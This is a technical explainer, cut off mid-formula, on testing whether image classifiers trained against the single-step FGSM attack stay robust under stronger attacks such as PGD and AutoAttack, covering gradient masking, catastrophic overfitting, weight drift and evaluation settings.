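# Testing whether adversarial robustness learned against one attack holds against stronger attacks

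## FGSM, PGD and robust accuracy

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. To measure robustness, researchers run an attack algorithm that searches for harmful alterations, then count the images that the network still classifies correctly. They also use these algorithms in training, because a network trained on altered images with their correct labels usually resists such alterations better. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) alters an image in a single step, which takes little computation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) builds up a harmful change over many small steps. A network trained on FGSM images may fail badly under PGD, so researchers need to test it with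 a stronger attack than the one used in training.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added an imperceptible pattern to a photograph and changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, gave it.

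Testing robustness to slightly altered images requires a numerical limit on the alteration. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask researchers to state a threat model for every defence, covering the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Studies of image classifiers usually assume that any wrong label counts as a success and that the attacker knows the network's weights, so "threat model" often means only the set of changes the attacker may make. The most common set is the l-infinity ball, which allows the attacker to change every pixel value, but each by no more than a limit ε, the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which allows each pixel value to move by up to eight levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

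A perturbation budget can also be too large for robust accuracy to be meaningful. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points to an earlier paper that tested only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier could score 70% on the resulting images.

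Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers do not keep to an l-infinity limit. They defend using the limit by arguing that a network that fails within such a narrow set of perturbations will almost certainly fail under more realistic sets.

### FGSM and the linear case

Christian Szegedy and others described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, but their method needed a slow optimisation for each image. Goodfellow and colleagues derived a faster method from their argument that neural networks behave almost linearly and that a linear model with many inputs is easy to fool. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, an attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. For an image, this shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

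FGSM applies this reasoning to a network as if it were linear:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel's value rises. FGSM uses only the sign of each rate, moving every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The attack requires one gradient computation.

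For a linear model, FGSM finds the most damaging change the budget allows. Take a classifier with three inputs and weights (2, −1, 0.5), and an input whose margin, the score in favour of the correct label, is 0.30. The classifier is right as long as the margin stays above zero. With ε = 0.1, FGSM changes the inputs by (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), which lowers the margin by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The total is 0.35, which equals ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, 3.5. The margin falls to −0.05 and the label flips. No other change within the budget lowers the margin more, because each input contributes to it separately and FGSM has already moved each one as far as allowed in the harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues ran the same attack on a logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25.

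In the linear case, a failed FGSM attack is as conclusive as a successful one. With a smaller budget of 0.08, the margin can fall by at most 0.28, which leaves it at 0.02. FGSM's failure therefore proves that no adversarial example exists within that budget.

This proof fails when the model is nonlinear, because the gradient describes the loss only at the point where the attack starts. Suppose a model has a single input, and changing that input by δ gives a margin of 0.30 − 14δ + 140δ². At δ = 0 the margin falls as δ increases, so FGSM takes its full step to δ = 0.1, where the margin is 0.30 again. The model still classifies that input correctly, but at δ = 0.05 the margin is −0.05 and the model is wrong.

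Real networks depart from the linear picture to varying degrees. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version lie in different linear regions of the network's input space, and that the network was markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This counts against linearity as a full explanation of adversarial examples, though crossing between regions barely weakens the attack if the gradient changes little. Mądry and colleagues report that at small perturbation budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to end up near the point PGD finds. Training can remove this agreement because, according to *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), a network can do well in single-step training by learning a loss that a linear approximation fits poorly, while adversarial examples remain.

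### Adversarial training and PGD

Adversarial training means training a network on adversarial examples that are regenerated as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues made this practical with FGSM, giving clean images and their FGSM versions equal weight in the training loss. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, this training reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The improvement is real but narrow, because the adversarial examples used for training and testing both came from FGSM.

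Mądry and colleagues put the aim of such training into one formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

For a given image, the attacker solves the maximum inside the brackets by finding the permitted change δ with the highest loss. The trainer solves the minimum outside by choosing weights that keep this worst loss low, on average over images and labels (the symbol E). If training brought the worst loss close to zero, no permitted change would fool the network, whatever algorithm the attacker used. But computing the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, as *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) notes, which in practice rules out an exact answer for large networks. Training therefore uses an attack to approximate the maximum, and the guarantee holds only to the extent that the attack comes close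 to it.

FGSM solves the inner problem as though the loss were linear. PGD, the attack that Mądry and colleagues built their training on, keeps checking the gradient as it goes:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Each step moves every pixel by a small step size α, then recomputes the gradient at the new image. The projection Π returns the image to the permitted set. Under an l-infinity limit, it clips any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value back to the limit. The attack usually begins at a random point inside the set, because a search that always starts from the same place can get stuck at a local peak of the loss. With a single step of size ε and no random start, PGD is the same attack as FGSM. On the curved margin above, PGD with α = 0.025 starts at zero, reaches δ = 0.05 in two steps and flips the label.

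For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of size 2 under a budget of 8, both on the 0-to-255 scale. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence is consistent with this for the networks they examined but, as they acknowledge, it cannot rule out a rare maximum with higher loss that all the runs missed.

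Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, estimate that PGD training with N steps takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training, while FGSM training takes about twice as long. Single-step training remains in use because it is faster, so it still matters whether the robustness it produces is genuine.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the upper bound

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. An image that the network gets wrong without any attack counts as a failure in both. The two figures should be reported together because making a network more robust can lower its clean accuracy. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some of them gave every image the same label.

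A robust accuracy without the name of its attack means little. Mądry and colleagues trained one MNIST network with PGD and then attacked it in several ways, all at the same budget of 0.3:

| Attack | Steps | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

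Every row uses the same network and differs only in how thoroughly the attack searches. Accuracy also fell under stronger attacks on their CIFAR-10 network, from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

True robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change. An attack tries only a few of those changes, so some images counted as robust may have adversarial examples that the attack missed. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) makes the same point about a single image, where a stronger attack may succeed after another has failed.

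The bound can be far above the true robust accuracy. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, re-examined published defences with an attack that estimates slopes from the network's outputs and needs no gradient. PixelDefend, a defence for CIFAR-10 images, had 75% accuracy under the kind of attack used in its original evaluation and less than 10% under theirs. A defence for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, fell from 75% to zero. In both cases, the adversarial examples existed but the earlier attacks had not found them. Uesato and colleagues also tried their attack on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, and its accuracy barely changed from 47%. This result supports the 47% figure but does not prove it, because only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs cover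 specific images and take too much computation for most networks of useful size.

Since the bound depends on the attack, papers label their robust accuracy figures with the attack's settings. PGD-50-10 means PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly in all ten attempts, so the attack can use up to 500 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM. That would hardly be practical in training, which would repeat it for every image in every pass through the data, but testing needs it only once per image. PGD-10 means ten steps and one start. The label omits the step size, which also affects the attack's strength; Wong and colleagues used 2/255 in their PGD-50-10 tests. Many papers also test with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks designed to run without tuning. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness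 with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced it.

### The test in its basic form

To test whether robustness learned against attack A holds against a stronger attack B, the tester trains several networks against A, identical except for their random choices. The tester then measures each network's accuracy on clean inputs, under A and under B. The gap for each network is its accuracy under A minus its accuracy under B. The result is the typical gap and how much it varies between networks. Both attacks must work within the same budget, or the gap will partly reflect the larger changes that B is allowed to make.

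Goodfellow and colleagues trained five networks from different random seeds. Four had an error rate of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, but these rates were for clean digits, not adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues tested a single network against progressively stronger attacks.

Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, come close to the full test. They trained networks with more than twenty methods, using three seeds for each, and attacked every network with PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-50 and AutoAttack. For plain PGD training on CIFAR-10, mean accuracy was 48.35% under PGD-10 and 44.33% under AutoAttack, a gap of about four points. Their tables give a standard deviation for each attack separately, but calculating how much the gap varied would require the results for each network. The tables also omit accuracy under FGSM, so for single-step methods they show accuracy under the stronger attacks but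 not how far it fell from accuracy under FGSM.

Single-step training can leave a network with no robustness to a stronger attack. Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples that started from the unmodified image. It classified 85.18% of clean images correctly, but 0.00% under PGD-50-10. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, as overfitting to the weaker attack used in training. In its example, accuracy under PGD-10 suddenly drops at around the thirteenth pass through the training data while accuracy under FGSM jumps, so a tester who measured only FGSM accuracy would have seen the network improve.

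## Why a network can resist FGSM and fail under PGD

### Label leaking

FGSM training first raised suspicion because its results looked too good. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported that an ImageNet classifier trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM images, even though FGSM is meant to cause errors.

The paper named this effect label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the loss for the correct label, so the pattern it adds to an image depends on that label. A network trained on many such patterns may learn to recognize the label from the pattern. By the paper's criterion, the label has leaked for an image if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. The effect vanished with attacks that did not use the true label, where accuracy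 was 77.3% on clean images and at most 73.4% on adversarial ones. The paper therefore advised against evaluating robustness with FGSM and recommended one-step attacks that do not directly use the label.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) disputed this explanation because it observed label leaking even when the attack did not use true labels. It pointed instead to the shape of the loss. Its measure of similarity between loss surfaces was slightly negative at some small budgets, and it argued that a step along the clean image's gradient then lowers the loss rather than raising it.

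The two explanations have different consequences for testing. If leaked labels were the whole problem, a one-step attack without labels would give a trustworthy figure. If training bends the loss so that one large step lands somewhere harmless, every one-step attack is suspect. Results from Mądry and colleagues support the wider suspicion, although they too use the term label leaking. They trained CIFAR-10 networks of two sizes on clean images, FGSM examples or PGD examples, and tested each network in all three ways:

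| Trained on | Network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Clean images | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| FGSM examples | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| PGD examples | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Under FGSM, the FGSM-trained networks were about 39 percentage points more accurate than the PGD-trained ones. Under PGD, they misclassified every image, doing slightly worse than networks trained without adversarial examples. PGD also uses the correct label, so access to the label cannot by itself make an attack harmless. Mądry and colleagues attribute the failure to the network overfitting to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces.

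The training loss didn't show this weakness either. For the simple network, the average loss on adversarial examples from the attack used in training was 0.0115 after FGSM training and 1.11 after PGD training, so by this measure alone, FGSM training appeared almost completely successful.

### How training can weaken the attack

An example with one variable shows how this can happen. Let d, between −1 and 1, be the perturbation. Suppose that the loss is 1 + 3d − 4d² and that the network makes an error whenever the loss exceeds 1.2. (Below d = −0.25 the formula gives negative values, which an ordinary classification loss cannot take, but only the shape of the curve matters here.)

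On the clean input, d = 0, the loss is 1 and the network classifies it correctly. The slope there is 3, so FGSM takes its full step up to d = 1. The loss there is 1 + 3 − 4 = 0, lower than on the clean input, so the attack has made the input easier to classify.

PGD with a step of 0.25 first moves to d = 0.25, where the loss is 1 + 0.75 − 0.25 = 1.5, which is above 1.2, so the attack succeeds on its first step. The loss peaks at 1.5625, at d = 0.375. The network makes errors for every d from about 0.07 to 0.68, or 30% of the permitted range, but FGSM misses them all because its single step goes past this interval.

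A second network has a loss of 1 + 0.1d. Its loss never exceeds 1.1, so it makes no errors anywhere in the range, and FGSM correctly finds its worst point at d = 1. Training that measures the worst case with FGSM will favor the first network, because FGSM finds a loss of 0 for the first and 1.1 for the second. The true maximum losses are 1.5625 and 1.1, so training that used them would favor the second network.

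*Ensemble Adversarial Training* describes the same choice for networks in general. When a single-step attack replaces the inner maximum of adversarial training, a sufficiently flexible network can reach a low training loss in two ways. It can become robust, so that no permitted change produces a high loss. Or it can reach what the paper calls a degenerate minimum, where

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

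The loss on the FGSM example is far below the worst loss the budget allows. Training can produce this gap because the weights determine both the network's answers and the gradient the attack uses to build its examples. The paper likens this to reward hacking, in which a system achieves a high score in a way its designer did not intend.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* looked for such a minimum in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, trained on a single-step attack that pushes each image towards the class the network considers least likely. On an ordinary Inception v3, this attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack reached, compared with 7% on the adversarially trained version. The paper also measured the cosine similarity between the single-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity was 0.13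 on the ordinary network and 0.02 on the trained one. The average gradient was larger in the trained network (0.17) than in the ordinary one (0.10), so training had not simply flattened the loss around each image.

This is gradient masking, in which the gradient misleads an attack although adversarial examples still exist. Two further experiments on the same network confirmed that they did. The network's error rate was 22.0% on clean images and only 26.6% under the single-step attack. Perturbations computed on a different network, Inception v4, raised it to 36.3%, so an attack made without the trained network's weights did better than one that used them. In the other experiment, adding a small random step before the single gradient step raised the error rate to 64.8%. Two gradient steps with no random step raised it to only 58.3%, so close to the image, a random direction worked better than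 the gradient. The masking was milder in a second trained network, Inception ResNet v2, where the error rate was 41.6% after two gradient steps and 37.5% after a random step and a gradient step.

A network might also resist FGSM by learning to recognise the patterns that FGSM adds, without making them any weaker. Tests on an Inception v4 with no adversarial training suggest that recognition does not fully explain the resistance. Perturbations generated using the ordinary Inception v3 gave Inception v4 an error rate of 39.2%, compared with 31.1% for those generated using the adversarially trained version. Inception v4 had not been trained on such patterns, so the lower error rate must have come from weaker perturbations.

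Gradient masking can make multi-step attacks fail too. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train an MNIST network against perturbations with a limit on each pixel, then attacked it with perturbations limited in total Euclidean size. PGD failed even when the limit was large enough to change which digit a person would see. An attack that used only the network's decisions, not its gradients, showed that the network was much more fragile. Mądry and colleagues suspect that the network had learned filters that cut off pixel values at a threshold, which hid the useful gradient.

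### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can end in the degenerate minimum. Wong and colleagues, who named catastrophic overfitting, found that a network can fail this way within a couple of epochs (passes through the training data). Accuracy under PGD fell to 0% on the training images as well as new ones, whereas ordinary overfitting leaves a network accurate on its training images.

Wong and colleagues suspected that the network fails under PGD because its training examples lack variety. Plain FGSM moves almost every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network may become robust at those values and nowhere in between. They checked this by running PGD on a collapsed network and on a healthy one. More of the perturbations lay between −ε and +ε on the collapsed network than on the healthy one, where they clustered near those limits.

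A random start gives FGSM these intermediate values. Adding one raised accuracy under PGD-50-10 from 0.00% to 44.01%, but then increasing the step to 16/255, twice the budget, returned accuracy to 0.00%. A step that long carries every pixel to or past its limit wherever the pixel starts, and clipping then puts it exactly on the limit, so the intermediate values disappear. Similarly, in the one-variable example, FGSM lands among the errors about 30% of the time when it takes one full step from a random d, but always misses them from d = 0.

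Single-step training can also produce a robust network. For small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues could calculate exact robustness at a perturbation budget of 0.1 instead of estimating it with an attack. It was 96.8% for a network trained on FGSM with a random start and 96.7% for one trained on PGD.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* scaled FGSM perturbations to fractions of their full length and measured accuracy at each, using the run whose accuracy under PGD-10 collapsed at around the thirteenth epoch. Before the collapse, longer perturbations reduced accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length and rose again beyond it, much like the curve in the one-variable example.

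That curve seems to be a consequence of the collapse, not its cause. The same work resumed training just before the breakdown and evaluated the network batch by batch (a batch is the group of images used for one weight update). The network stayed robust for about 140 batches. Over the next 250 or so, its accuracy under PGD-10 fell to zero, while perturbations in the FGSM direction became almost harmless at every length. It was only after this that short FGSM perturbations became effective again and a new decision boundary, the border between regions the network assigns to different classes, appeared between the clean image and its FGSM version. So while the network was losing its robustness, PGD must have found its adversarial examples in directions other than FGSM's.

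Catastrophic overfitting also occurs with one-step attacks other than FGSM. DeepFool estimates the distance to the nearest decision boundary and moves the image just far enough to cross it, so the size of its perturbations varies from image to image. When *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* trained with a single step of DeepFool at a budget of 8/255, accuracy under PGD-10 began to fall at around epoch 36 and reached zero at around epoch 65. This collapse was slower than with FGSM, and DeepFool's perturbations shrank until they did little harm. Unlike after FGSM training, longer perturbations still did more damage than shorter ones, and no new decision boundary appeared along the attack's direction.

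In both cases, clean images ended up closer to a decision boundary, and the training attack no longer exploited this. FGSM's fixed step length can therefore explain only part of the phenomenon, although the DeepFool evidence comes from one architecture on one dataset.

### Weight drift

Most explanations of the collapse concern the attack or the loss. In the single-author preprint *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) instead studies how the network's weights change. Pan trained a ResNet18, a mid-sized image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at a perturbation budget of 8/255, saving the network every 100 batches to observe the collapse. It occurred between epochs 19 and 21 in all three seeds.

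Each time, Pan saved two sets of weights. One was the current set. The other was an exponential moving average, which after every update keeps 99.95% of its old value and takes 0.05% from the current weights. Over the 100 batches in which the collapse happened, the two sets behaved very differently:

| Measurement | Current weights, before | Current weights, after | Averaged weights, throughout |
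|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under PGD-10 | 44% | 11% | 44–46% |
| Clean accuracy | 73% | 80% | – |
| Cosine between FGSM and PGD directions | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.75–0.83 |

Clean accuracy rose while robustness vanished, and a weak multi-step attack also failed to reveal the loss. The broken network had 86% accuracy under PGD-3, which used three steps of 2/255. Measurements every 50 batches did show an early sign. The cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before accuracy under PGD-10 fell.

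Pan then asked why training does not repair the damage. For 12 pairs of averaged and current weights, six saved before the collapse and six after, Pan moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the FGSM training loss along the way. The loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level on every path. On the paths that ended after the collapse, accuracy under PGD-10 fell by 69% to 77% of its value, mostly past the 60% to 80% mark. Because the training loss hardly changes in this direction, its gradient does almost nothing to bring the weights back. Pan's explanation is that random noise in the updates can then carry the current weights out of the robust region, while averaging cancels much of the noise, so the averaged weights stay there.

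The near-constant loss calls for some caution because Pan's training softens the target labels, with label smoothing of 0.4, so even a perfect network has a substantial loss. With ten classes, the usual formula gives a loss of about 1.4 for a perfect fit and 2.3 for uniform guessing. A 7.5% change in the loss therefore covers roughly 15% of that range, which is modest but not negligible.

The average may also be stable because it changes slowly, which is a simpler explanation than cancelled noise. After 100 batches, only about 5% of an average of this kind comes from the new weights, so it would stay robust for a while even if the current weights were moving steadily in one direction. Pan's data from other runs give this explanation mixed support. In the training logs that Pan and Yao released with their benchmark, 11 CIFAR-10 runs collapsed. The average collapsed too in four of them, 6 to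 24 epochs later, but never did in the other seven, which a short delay alone does not explain. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the average later collapsed in all nine runs for which Pan could recover the data.

Training can go back to the averaged weights if they are still robust when the current ones fail. Pan built a guard that measures accuracy under PGD-10 on 1,000 held-out images after every epoch, and replaces the current weights with their average if accuracy is more than 8 points below the best so far. Pan combined the guard with a single-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and adversarial images. Without the guard, two of four CIFAR-10 seeds collapsed, to 7.57% and 7.48% accuracy under AutoAttack. With it, all four stayed robust, at 50.45% on average.

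The evidence that the reset itself kept the network robust comes mainly from one seed, because the guard acted in only one of the four guarded runs. The controls for that seed are persuasive. A reset at a fixed epoch, with no detector, gave 49.99%, while a guard with a threshold of 10 points acted one epoch too late and left the network at 7.94%. The other seed that had collapsed without the guard stayed robust with it even though the guard never acted, so something else must have prevented the collapse. Pan notes that adding measurements to a run alters its random choices and can change which seeds collapse. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

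The reset fails for plain FGSM training, the method on which Pan observed the drift. The guarded network reached 38.34% under AutoAttack, about the same as the benchmark's result for FGSM training without the guard, and a network pulled continuously towards the average ended at 0.00%. Pan's explanation is that the drift has a persistent direction and eventually moves the average too. That explanation weakens part of the theory, which assumes a drift with no persistent direction. The observations on plain FGSM support the claim that the training loss barely opposes the drift, but random noise is a less convincing explanation of the drift's cause.

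### Rival explanations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) attribute the collapse to a loss of local linearity. They argue that single-step training fails when gradients at different points of the permitted set stop pointing in similar directions. If so, this alignment should decline no later than robustness does, and a penalty that preserves it should prevent the collapse. The early decline in cosine similarity that Pan measured fits the first prediction. According to *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, such a penalty does prevent the collapse but requires more computation. The explanation also extends to DeepFool, which assumes a locally straight decision boundary. After both kinds of collapse, a multi-step version of DeepFool needed more steps to find an adversarial example, which suggests that the boundary had become less straight.

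*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* provides evidence against a related claim by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, that a random start helps mainly by making the average perturbation smaller. Leaving out the clipping after a random start can only make perturbations larger, yet it raised accuracy under PGD-50-10 from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training remained stable at budgets up to 11/255. Shorter steps do, however, avoid the collapse in plain FGSM training.

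Lin, Yu and Liu (2023) focus on abnormal adversarial examples, training examples on which the attack lowers the loss it was meant to raise. The point d = 1 in the one-variable example is one. If these examples cause the collapse, they should multiply as it begins, and suppressing them should prevent it. Label leaking shows that they exist, since accuracy on FGSM images can exceed clean accuracy only if the attack corrects some of the network's mistakes. But suppressing them has given uneven results. In the benchmark figures that Pan reproduces, a method based on this idea averaged 47.38% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with little variation between seeds. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, it averaged 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so at least some runs had lost most of their robustness. Abnormal examples are also expected once the loss is no longer locally linear,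 so this account is hard to separate from the previous one.

Two newer proposals concern what the network learns. One, from 2025, holds that it forgets cross-class features, which are features shared by several classes. If so, the network must not need those features to classify clean images, because clean accuracy rises during the collapse. The forgetting should also be spread across many layers. Pan found some evidence of this. Restoring only the parts of the network that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to just 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. This result is consistent with forgotten features, but many other changes to the weights could be just as widespread.

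The other proposal, from 2026, compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden shortcut by which a particular pattern in the input triggers a particular answer. If the FGSM perturbation is the trigger, accuracy should be high when the full pattern is present and lower when it is incomplete. This fits the higher accuracy on FGSM images than on clean ones, and the low point in accuracy at 20% of the perturbation's length. It fits DeepFool less well, because after the collapse in DeepFool training, the attack's perturbations became short and weak, and the network could classify them correctly without recognising any pattern. A shortcut may therefore explain how FGSM-trained networks behave after the collapse, but not why single-step training breaks down in general.

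Most of these accounts are compatible. Gradients may stop agreeing first, the attack may then produce abnormal examples, and the network may learn a shortcut from them, while the weights drift in a direction that the training loss does little to oppose. The accounts conflict over whether the collapse lowers the training loss. The degenerate minimum and the backdoor both imply that a collapsed network fits its FGSM examples better, and the sudden jump in FGSM accuracy on training images in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* supports this. But Pan found that the loss did not improve between the robust weights and the collapsed ones. The loss may fall later, as training continues after the collapse, or label smoothing may have hidden the improvement. Repeating Pan's measurement along the same paths with ordinary labels, and again several epochs later, would help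 distinguish these possibilities.

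## Choosing and checking the stronger attack

A network with almost no robustness can pass the test if the second attack is too weak. The broken network in Pan's weight-drift experiment, for instance, kept 86% accuracy under PGD-3. Carlini and colleagues also warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it is the strongest one known, because training has adapted the network to it. No attack is strongest on every network, so testers should run several, in this order:

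1. Fix the threat model and keep the same perturbation budget for every attack.
2. Measure clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack.
3. Run PGD with more and more steps until robust accuracy stops falling.
4. Add random restarts.
5. Change the loss function that PGD maximises.
6. Run AutoAttack.
7. If the defence has features that these attacks do not account for, design an attack for it.

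The threat model should give the attacker full knowledge of the defence. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the network. New random numbers drawn for each prediction qualify, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. Attacks outside the stated threat model can show that a defence has limited use, but they do not refute the robustness claimed within that model.

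### Step size and number of steps

The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength unless the step size is also known. A random start can put a pixel at one edge of its permitted range when the most harmful value is at the other edge, 2ε away. When Mądry and colleagues tested their networks at different budgets, they used 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, for a total of 2.5ε, which is enough to reach the edge from any starting point and still move along it. Their seven-step training attack on CIFAR-10 could move a pixel by only 14 levels in total, so it could not cross the full range of 16 levels. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) used 20 steps of 0.25ε, or 5ε in total, with three restarts.

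Steps that are too large cause a different problem, which more steps cannot fix. Suppose the loss is 1 + 3d − 4d², as in the earlier one-variable example, but the network makes an error only when the loss exceeds 1.55. With a step of 0.25, PGD moves from d = 0 to 0.25, then alternates between 0.5 and 0.25. The loss is 1.5 at both points, so the attack fails however long it runs. With a step of 0.125, PGD reaches d = 0.375 on the third step, where the loss is 1.5625, and the attack succeeds.

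*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) saves computation by stopping fixed-step PGD when it returns to an earlier image. If the network is deterministic, the attack would only repeat the same path from there, so stopping doesn't weaken it.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success rate against the number of steps, then doubling the steps to see whether the attack succeeds on more images. For CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, they expect gradient attacks with a step size of 1/255 to converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though they cite a case that needed a million.

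The cycling example would pass this check, so the tester should vary the step size too. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, from 2ε to ε/100, on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The loss levelled off after a few steps except at very small step sizes, which did not end with better results. When they compared three step sizes on 43 networks, ε/4 most often gave the lowest accuracy.

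### Random restarts

Restarts help when the result of an attack depends on where it begins. In the experiment with 100,000 random starts per image, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD finished at points about as far apart as random points in the permitted set, and that the directions to these points were nearly perpendicular to each other. The losses were still tightly clustered, so a single run probably gets close to the highest loss that PGD can find.

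Even so, using 20 starts instead of one lowered the accuracy of their MNIST network by 2.5 to 2.8 percentage points. The two findings are compatible because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the predicted label of an image near a decision boundary. The experiment with 100,000 starts also covered only a few images, whereas the accuracy figures cover the whole test set.

Restarts help most on images where each run has a modest chance of success. If PGD fools the network from 20% of starting points around an image, one run fails 80% of the time, but ten independent runs all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starts have worked well in earlier studies.

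Restarts can't make up for a poor loss function. If the gradient is zero throughout the permitted set, every run stays where it starts.

### Why the loss function matters

PGD usually maximises cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers use in training. The network gives each class a score, or logit, z, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p. Croce and Hein write the gradient of the cross-entropy for an image with correct label y as

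$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is almost certain of the correct label, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms are nearly zero. For example, scores of 4, 2 and 0, with the correct class first, give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which leave a usable gradient. Multiplying the scores by 100 doesn't change any of the network's predictions, but the second probability falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the computed gradient is also zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

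Training can push a network towards such scores, because scaling them up lowers the cross-entropy on every image it already classifies correctly. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the scores by a constant alone gave a much more accurate measure of robustness.

The Carlini–Wagner loss avoids probabilities. It takes the highest score among the wrong classes and subtracts the correct class's score, so it is positive exactly when the network is wrong. It still depends on the scale of the scores, which could in principle cause trouble again. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

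$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

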